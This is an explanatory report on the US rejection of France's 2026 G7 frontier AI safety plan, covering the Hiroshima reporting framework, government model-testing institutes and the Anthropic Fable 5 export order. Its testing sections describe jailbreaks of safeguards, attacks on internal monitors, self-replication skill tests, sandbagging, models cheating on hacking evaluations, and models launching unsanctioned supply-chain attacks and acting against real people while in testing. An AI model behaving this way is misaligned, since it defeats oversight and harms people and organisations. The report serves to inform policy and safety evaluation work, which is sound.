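# The US refusal of France's plan for a G7 group on frontier AI safety, November 2026

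## The G7 and its work on AI before 2026

On 4 November 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, told the French Senate that the United States was unwilling to join the other six G7 countries in a common statement on the safety of the most capable AI models. France chaired the G7 that year, and at two ministerial meetings, in September and October, Le Hénanff had sought agreement on a high-level group of senior officials who would assess such models and share information on risks and incidents. A White House official told Politico that the plan would create needless bureaucracy, according to a Greek account of Politico's article, *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026).

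Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Assessing a model's risks means working out what harm it could do, through misuse or its own failure, and how likely and severe that harm would be. Testers might check, for instance, whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. An incident is an event in which a model caused harm, or came close to it, through misuse or unintended behaviour. Examples would include a model that helped a thief break into a bank's network, or one that deleted a company's files while organising them.

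### How the G7 decides

The G7 brings together the governments of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. The European Union also takes part but never holds the chair. According to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the G7's digital ministers discussed AI security with the EU and the OECD at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the meeting as guests, but only for a separate item on protecting young people online.

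The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff, so the country that holds the yearly presidency sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts. France held the presidency in 2026 and the United States follows in 2027. Between meetings, officials from the national ministries continue the work in working groups. The G7 sets these up fairly freely. In December 2025, for example, the digital ministers announced a pilot working group on quantum technologies. Such a group depends on the members' willingness to send people and on the next presidency's interest in keeping it going.

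The members also never vote. A common text passes once no government objects to it, so a single member can block a sentence or the whole document. In May 2026, two days before the digital ministers were to finish a declaration in Paris, French officials told reporters that Washington would not commit to tackling the tech sector's environmental impact. Herrero (2026) reported in *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech* that they called the environment the hardest subject to get a consensus on. When a member objects, the presidency can soften or cut the passage. If the objection concerns the main point of the text, the presidency can give up on a common document and publish one of its own.

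That choice explains why the G7 issues both joint declarations and chair's statements. The G7 (2025) ministerial declaration from Montreal, which closed Canada's presidency, is a joint declaration. It opens with "We, the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology (IDT) Ministers", and every government present makes each promise in it. These promises are not legally binding, and a government that breaks one faces embarrassment at most. In a chair's statement, the presidency reports on its own authority what the ministers discussed. It can record that they considered an idea, or even saw merit in it, without any other government having promised to act.

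The distinction is a little less clear in practice. John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, who counts the promises in G7 documents, describes the chair's summary of the 2025 leaders' summit as "agreed" and finds two commitments in it. A presidency can therefore seek the other members' agreement to a text issued only in its own name, and whether they agreed matters more than whose name is on it.

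G7 members have largely kept their assessed commitments on AI, even though nobody can enforce them. According to Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, compliance with the leaders' AI commitments averaged 92%, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. But the 92% is based on only four of about a hundred AI commitments, and some of the four were easy to keep. The one from the 2019 summit in Biarritz, which scored 100%, was a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". A promise to give other governments information about a dangerous model would be much harder to keep, and the record contains no similar commitment.

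### The Hiroshima AI Process and its reports

G7 leaders made 24 commitments on AI at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. Kirton classes 21 of them as dealing with risks, which seems generous, since the list includes lifelong learning, investment in AI and its use by small companies. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) reads the G7 texts from that period as mainly about benefits, with some attention to risk, which fits the wording better. The leaders made only two more AI commitments at their summits over the next four years.

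OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought AI back to the G7's attention. Japan held the presidency in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. By the end of the year the talks, which became known as the Hiroshima AI Process, had produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

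The code, the G7's main text on AI risk, contains 11 voluntary actions. Developers are to test their systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons, invest in cybersecurity and respect intellectual property. Kraus notes that the code also covers evaluations of whether a model could copy itself. Much of it originated in the United States. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, has said that the code was "built heavily upon" promises that the leading AI companies had already made to that White House.

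Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring who followed the voluntary code, and the OECD tried out a questionnaire that summer. The resulting Hiroshima reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen developers that had agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Six of the thirteen are American, seven are Japanese and none is European.

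Developers answer questions in seven sections, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first section covers how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks, and the second how it manages them and keeps its systems secure. The remaining sections cover what it publishes about its systems, how it handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it pays for and what it does for the wider public good. The questions concern an organisation's practices and policies, so a developer can answer them all properly without giving test results for any particular model.

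In April 2025 the OECD published the first 19 sets of answers. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the final total for that round at 25. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers, whereas the first version used only free text. According to 春夏冬, 31 organisations had answered it by 2 October, six more than in the whole first round. But the OECD had redesigned the questionnaire with "a particular focus on small and medium enterprises" and opened it to organisations that only use or supply advanced AI, so the increase does not necessarily mean more reports from the handful of companies that build frontier models.

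The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round of reports that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But it relied on what the companies had written about themselves. The reports also let customers and rivals compare how developers describe their testing.

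The OECD does not check those accounts against the models. Each organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and OECD staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a developer writes that outside experts examined its newest model for help with biological weapons and found nothing alarming, the OECD may ask for supporting documents, but it does not run the model or repeat the experts' work. It also warns that a place on its public list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the developer follows the code.

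The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if its report is inaccurate or its conduct does not match what it reported. The secretariat does not check the substance of the reports, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would presumably have to discover the problem.

The reporting system is also poorly suited to urgent warnings. An organisation has to report once a year, and the OECD publishes its answers in full. This is reasonable for describing policies, but it is a poor way to warn six other governments that a model released last week has done something dangerous. A company or government is also unlikely to put the details of a newly discovered security hole on a public website. Governments developed their own model testing separately from the G7, in national institutes.

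### The turn to growth in 2025

Canada took over the presidency in 2025 and shifted the G7's focus to promoting the use of AI. At their June summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity, with plans to speed up adoption, meet AI's demand for energy and help small businesses start using it. Kraus notes that the statement never uses the word "safety". The dangers it mentions are the strain on power grids and the chance that some people miss out on the technology; it does not mention AI-assisted biological threats or deepfake fraud. Kirton counts 47 commitments in the statement, eight of which recognise any risk.

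The digital ministers took the same approach in Montreal that December. They treated AI as a growth issue, presented a blueprint for adoption by small firms and set up a network of officials who run AI projects in government. Their declaration gave the Hiroshima work only a short passage. The ministers credited the reporting framework with helping users to trust advanced AI "through voluntary actions by AI providers", and encouraged the OECD to produce guidance to make the reports easier to understand. They did not propose that anyone verify the reports, and the declaration does not mention testing frontier models or telling one another about incidents.

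Canada was following a wider shift in emphasis away from safety. In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to summits in Britain and South Korea that had concentrated on safety. France devoted most of the summit to investment and economic opportunity. Even so, according to Kirton, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to accept the closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted it. Signatories of the declaration, which was not a treaty, undertook among other things to make AI more transparent and to address the risks it could pose to the integrity of information.

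Vice President JD Vance gave the American reasons from the stage. "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," he said, as quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, and he called for international rules that foster the technology instead of strangling it. The White House made this position policy in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which says too many international efforts on AI have "advocated for burdensome regulations" and criticizes "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". The plan also says that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", which anticipates the answer France would get in 2026. The plan does address some risks. But Kraus points out that the topics the administration most wanted out of AI policy (misinformation, diversity and climate change) all appear in the G7's code,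 and suggests that officials may have come to distrust any international talk of AI risk because of them.

France's support for strict rules also wavered. In 2022 it proposed that the EU's draft AI Act should cover general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it was arguing, with Germany and Italy, that the developers of such models should regulate themselves. Kraus connects the change with Mistral, the French AI company founded that year. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs, and warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral". In December 2025 Macron agreed with Xi Jinping to cooperate on AI. France's position by then was roughly that it welcomed international declarations on AI and talks with any country, as long as neither held back a European competitor to the American companies.

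Paris and Washington had both approved the texts from Kananaskis and Montreal, so on paper their positions were fairly close. Kirton saw this as reason to expect that the G7's work on AI would continue under France and then under the United States, since President Trump had been "fully on board" in 2025. Kraus, writing four months earlier, had thought the administration likely to resist any international AI talks with "regulatory undertones". The 2025 agreements cannot show whose judgment was better, because neither committed Washington on the point in dispute, which was sharing what it knew about the dangers of American models.

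## How governments came to test frontier models

Britain opened the first government institute for testing frontier models in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, France and the EU set up their own bodies within about fifteen months. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff run the models and record what happens, which the OECD does not do under the Hiroshima reporting framework.

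Part of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its release, while the company can still fix a fault or hold the model back. This timing matters most for open-weight models, because their developers put the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward.

### From the agreement to the report

A pre-deployment test begins with an agreement between the institute and the company. In May 2026 CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which MeriTalk reported date from August 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government staff evaluate models before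 release and keep testing them afterwards. Experts from other departments can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

The institute then needs access to the model, and what it can find out depends on which version it gets. Through the public interface, testers can see how the finished product responds to a dangerous request. But if the model refuses, they learn only that its safeguards worked that time, not whether it has the dangerous skill. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. UK AISI can likewise switch off the filters companies use to block help with hacking.

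Testers need access to a company's own systems and files to answer some questions. UK AISI has attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models, to find out what the monitors miss. Testers in Britain have no right to see internal documents, such as incident records and the results of the company's own tests, which would show them what the company already knows. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of incident reports among the gaps in the British system.

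Cyberattack tests range from short puzzles to simulated break-ins. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI grades these exercises by the experience a person would need, which at expert level is usually more than ten years. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which UK AISI published in April 2026, reported that this Anthropic model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete such a task before April 2025. A real attack takes dozens of steps in a row, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are networks of target machines, and has the model attack one on its own.

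For biology and chemistry, testers start by asking models hard questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on which people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models surpassed the human biology score in 2024. Testers also ask a model for laboratory instructions, which another model marks out of ten. A mark below five means at least one essential part is missing. The institute tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check whether the marks were meaningful.

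Questions and instructions measure the model alone, but a government wants to know how much the model adds to what a person could do anyway. UK AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. Those who used the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This is a large effect on planning, but a written test doesn't capture the ways laboratory work can go wrong when someone carries out the plan.

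Loss of control means that a model escapes or resists human direction. Testers study this risk by breaking it into parts. UK AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks, buying computing power from a cloud provider and keeping a copy running there. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power and worst at the later steps.

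A model that can do such things may never try, so the institute also studies how models behave when nobody has asked them to misbehave. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that others rely on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Testers assess the safeguards separately. They pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the model's refusals across many kinds of harmful request. By December 2025 UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested, though in some cases this had become much harder. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second. Both figures are for biological misuse, which companies guard against most heavily, and the institute found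 the safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past.

The testers then tell the company what they found. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards and make release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. But the company decides whether to release the model, and it can do so even if the institute considers a weakness unacceptable.

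The public sees only part of the results. UK AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon is also a partial guide to making one. It also sometimes withholds the names of models, as it did for the two in the jailbreak comparison. NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement did not include the findings, so other governments cannot learn much from it about any particular model.

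### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to put the weights online, where anyone could download them, by the 27th. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on the 23rd, a few days before that deadline.

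They used two tests. One was ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model has to build an exploit, a program that turns the flaw into an attack. It earns credit for milestones that range from reaching the faulty code and crashing it to running arbitrary code on the target machine, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, which the best models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

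The other test was a cyber range named The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once. GLM-5.2 got to step 11. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable finished in six and seven of their ten attempts.

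UK AISI had used the same range in April, so the figures also give a rough idea of the pace of progress. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Chinese model from July therefore scored slightly above April's second-best result on this one range. That is consistent with a separate UK AISI estimate from July 2026 that two other leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on hacking. Estimating this lag may be the most practical use of such a test for a government, since it suggests how long defenders have before a skill becomes available to anyone with enough hardware.

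UK AISI and CAISI called the work preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, while estimates for other models draw on more tasks. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built with a route to the end. The single finished attack is evidence that the model can take over a small, badly defended network once someone has let it in, but not that it could do the same to a bank with a security team.

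The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but a member of the public would face those safeguards. The safeguards on Kimi K3, the Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So although the American models were better at hacking in the test, Kimi K3 could still have been easier for a criminal to use.

### How much a result proves

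When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, testers know that it has the skill, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that anyone reading a cyber result should consider how much computing the testers had allowed, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit the limit of 100 million tokens. Results also depend on the software that testers build around a model to give it tools and instructions. After two weeks of working on that software, UK AISI raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by almost 10 percentage points without changing the model.

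Scores can also be too high. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. A model that finds a shortcut to the hidden text gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown, unless someone reads the record of what it did.

A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. As of December 2025 it had not found a model doing so unprompted, but its detection methods became less accurate when it moved from small models to a larger one with a more complicated task. The lack of detected cases is therefore little reassurance about larger models. For now, sandbagging is more a concern about future tests than a known flaw in past ones, but the concern grows as models get better at telling a test from real use.

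Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had given the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, access to the open internet and switched off its filters, as a capable attacker might. It later disclosed that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and in October it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute has since tightened its security, but an incident at one of the world's most experienced institutes gives companies a legitimate reason to limit how many places receive a model without safeguards.

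### The institutes and their powers

UK AISI began as the AI Safety Institute. It was testing unreleased models by February 2024 and had more than 30 technical researchers by that May. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a ministerial statement, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, tied its work to national security and to protecting citizens from crime (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By the end of that year the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It has working arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a Lords debate in June 2026, the government counted it among "only a handful of organisations" that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

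All of this access depends on the companies' goodwill. UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot compel a company to hand over a model, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called a critical gap in November 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government added a clause to a cybersecurity bill before Parliament. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It is unclear whether an American company would comply.

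The American institute also has expertise but weak powers. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated its agreements with the companies. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis by the New York policy organisation Asia Society, describes CAISI as the largest pool of testing expertise in the US government, but notes that it does not license models or control their release. An executive order of June 2026 encouraged companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, for classified tests of hacking skill, but this was also voluntary.

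In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and the Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. In June, officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing evaluations while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI still published its report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. The reported pause may have been aimed mainly at American models, but one exception is weak evidence for that. Other parts of the government also test models. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has examined Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

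France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025. The institute is a partnership of existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. Inria had been working with the British institute since February 2024. In July 2026 INESIA published advice on testing with limited time, computing, access and expertise. It recommends first asking which decision a test will inform, and running quick tests that use few resources to see whether longer ones are worthwhile.

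Japan opened its institute in February 2024. Canada followed that November, with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Like INESIA, neither can order a company to provide an unreleased model. In the EU, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, does this work. Unlike all the others, it has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Germany and Italy take part in the EU's work, and Germany also signed a joint statement on AI safety and security with Britain in June 2026.

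### The International Network

The institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the G7 countries therefore belong to it directly, and Germany and Italy belong through the EU. The network has run joint exercises in which several institutes carry out the same tests. The second, in February 2025, covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

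The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part with the European Commission, according to UK AISI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the areas tested. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

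The participants were more interested in comparing their testing methods than in ranking the models. Agents make this comparison necessary because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it answers, and testers must make many choices about how it works. One institute might allow twice as many tokens as another, supply better tools or give credit for a half-finished task. Their scores for the same model would then differ even if neither had made a mistake. In the earlier exercise on languages, safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the marks that models gave. French testers can therefore learn little from a Japanese score unless they know how it was produced.

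The members changed the Network's mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

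The United States took an active part in this change. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) noted that the consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated testing, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Yet the United States is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The Trump administration seems to have been comfortable with international work on how to measure a model, particularly when US methods were the starting point. This is some evidence that it would not refuse all joint work on testing.

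The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guide is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and decide what records to keep. It builds on testing guidance from NIST, an American agency. Alongside the guide, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while holding back material that could help an attacker. The guide makes it easier for one government to understand another's results, but it does not oblige anyone to share them, and a government that finds something alarming in an unreleased model can keep the finding to itself.

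### Dependence on American companies

Outside China, nearly all the companies that build frontier models are American. France has Mistral, but no G7 country except the US has a developer at the level of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. British, French, Japanese and Canadian testers therefore depend on foreign companies for access, which the companies can legally withdraw. The companies have reasons to keep providing it, because the institutes find faults for free, and a company that turned away UK AISI after years of cooperation would raise suspicions that it was hiding something. Those reasons have been enough to get the British early access to several of the most capable models.

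They are weaker for an institute with fewer specialists, which has less to offer in return. The companies also have to keep on good terms with their own government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the United States test new models before UK AISI did. The White House had apparently dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

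Foreign governments need less cooperation to test open-weight models. Once Moonshot publishes the weights of a model like Kimi K3, any institute with enough computers can test it, even if Moonshot or the Chinese government objects. To test an unreleased American model, the same institute needs the developer's consent and, in practice, probably the US government's tolerance.

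## May and June 2026: the Paris declaration, the Anthropic order and the Évian summit

On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers agreed a joint declaration in Paris. The declaration is the best record of what the United States would accept on AI risk before France asked for more.

### The Paris declaration

The G7 (2026) declaration covers four subjects: secure AI, small firms' use of AI, digital technology's use of energy and resources, and children's safety online. On secure AI, the ministers recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses, and that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities".

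The list oddly omits nuclear weapons, although the US government tests whether models can help with them. It also omits loss of control. "Design flaws" could perhaps cover that, but the ministers did not spell it out. They wrote of "advanced AI", never of frontier models, and used the word "safety" only about people online. They said AI itself should be "secure, responsible and trustworthy". The wording was probably deliberate, like the new names of the British and American institutes. The British government's web page *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* still put "AI safety" first in its summary of the commitments (UK government, 2026).

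The ministers' main new promise on AI risk was to bring together "various stakeholders", including the OECD and members of the International Network, for talks on improving "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". A risk assessment framework is the set of rules by which a developer or government decides which dangers to look for, how to measure them and which results are serious enough to act on. One company might call a model high-risk if it helps a beginner plan work with a pathogen, and another only if it helps a trained biologist. Someone reading both companies' reports can't tell whether "high risk" means the same thing in each. Comparable frameworks would solve that problem, but creating them wouldn't require any company or government to share test results.

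This was close to what the Trump administration already supported in the Network, where CAISI had pushed its own guidance on measurement. The ministers also gave the talks the aims of "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI", which have little to do with risk.

The declaration's wording shows how firmly the governments supported each piece of work. On the environmental cost of AI, where Washington had refused to commit itself, the ministers merely "note the French Presidency's efforts". On research into the digital services that children use, "the French Presidency will initiate discussions". On risk assessment, the ministers wrote "we will initiate discussions", which committed all seven governments. This was a small promise, because they only had to start the talks "under France's G7 presidency", which ended in December, and they set no date for a result. They welcomed the US presidency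 of 2027 without asking the United States to continue the talks.

The rest of the AI passage mostly continued older work. The ministers praised the revised Hiroshima reporting framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for aligning approaches to risk assessment. They planned further exchanges between national experts on detecting AI-generated content, which might feed into a French tool that combines several detectors. They also acknowledged the G7's Cyber Working Group, which had taken up AI that year among other subjects.

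The United States had therefore agreed that AI models can be flawed, that criminals and hostile states may misuse them for attacks and some kinds of weapons, and that governments need to understand advanced AI. It had also agreed to discuss comparing risk assessment methods. It had not agreed to test models jointly, share its own testers' findings with other governments, tell them about incidents or set up a new body. France would need a new agreement for any of these.

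### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find and fix security holes.

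Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

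Export controls let the department require a licence before an American company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access to the technology inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

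The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company worked out that the concern was a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same attack code, even Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

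Most of what is publicly known about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. But its central claim is specific enough that anyone with Amazon's report and access to the named models could check it. If the claim is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they did not already have. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI's view. UK AISI was among the testers who attacked the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The order, as Anthropic described it, had no exception for citizens of Britain or any other allied country.

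The government still had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at hacking than any other model and nearly all human experts. The version on public sale differed from it in having safeguards, and outsiders had got past part of them within days. How alarming that was depended on how one measures a jailbreak, and Anthropic admitted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

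Anthropic began drafting a framework for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. A government that regarded any breach of these safeguards as unacceptable could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The dispute was over risk assessment frameworks, which the ministers had promised to compare, and a product used around the world was at stake.

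Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, while Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both, telling the company in a second letter that it no longer needed a licence to export either model (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign organisations. As of 30 June only a set of American ones had it back, and despite the end of the controls, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over its other partners at home and abroad.

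To achieve this, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the US government that it would give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, and send them its reports on attackers before publication. An allied government would also want much of this information about a model its citizens use. Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become the start of a template for global coordination, but it made the promises only to Washington.

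The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Foreign governments therefore couldn't treat the episode as a private dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

### How the allies reacted

The order came on the Friday before G7 leaders were due in Évian-les-Bains, in the French Alps, on Monday. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in Ireland on his way there. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that Carney called the order a reason to "build out and diversify" and argued in a Dublin speech that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

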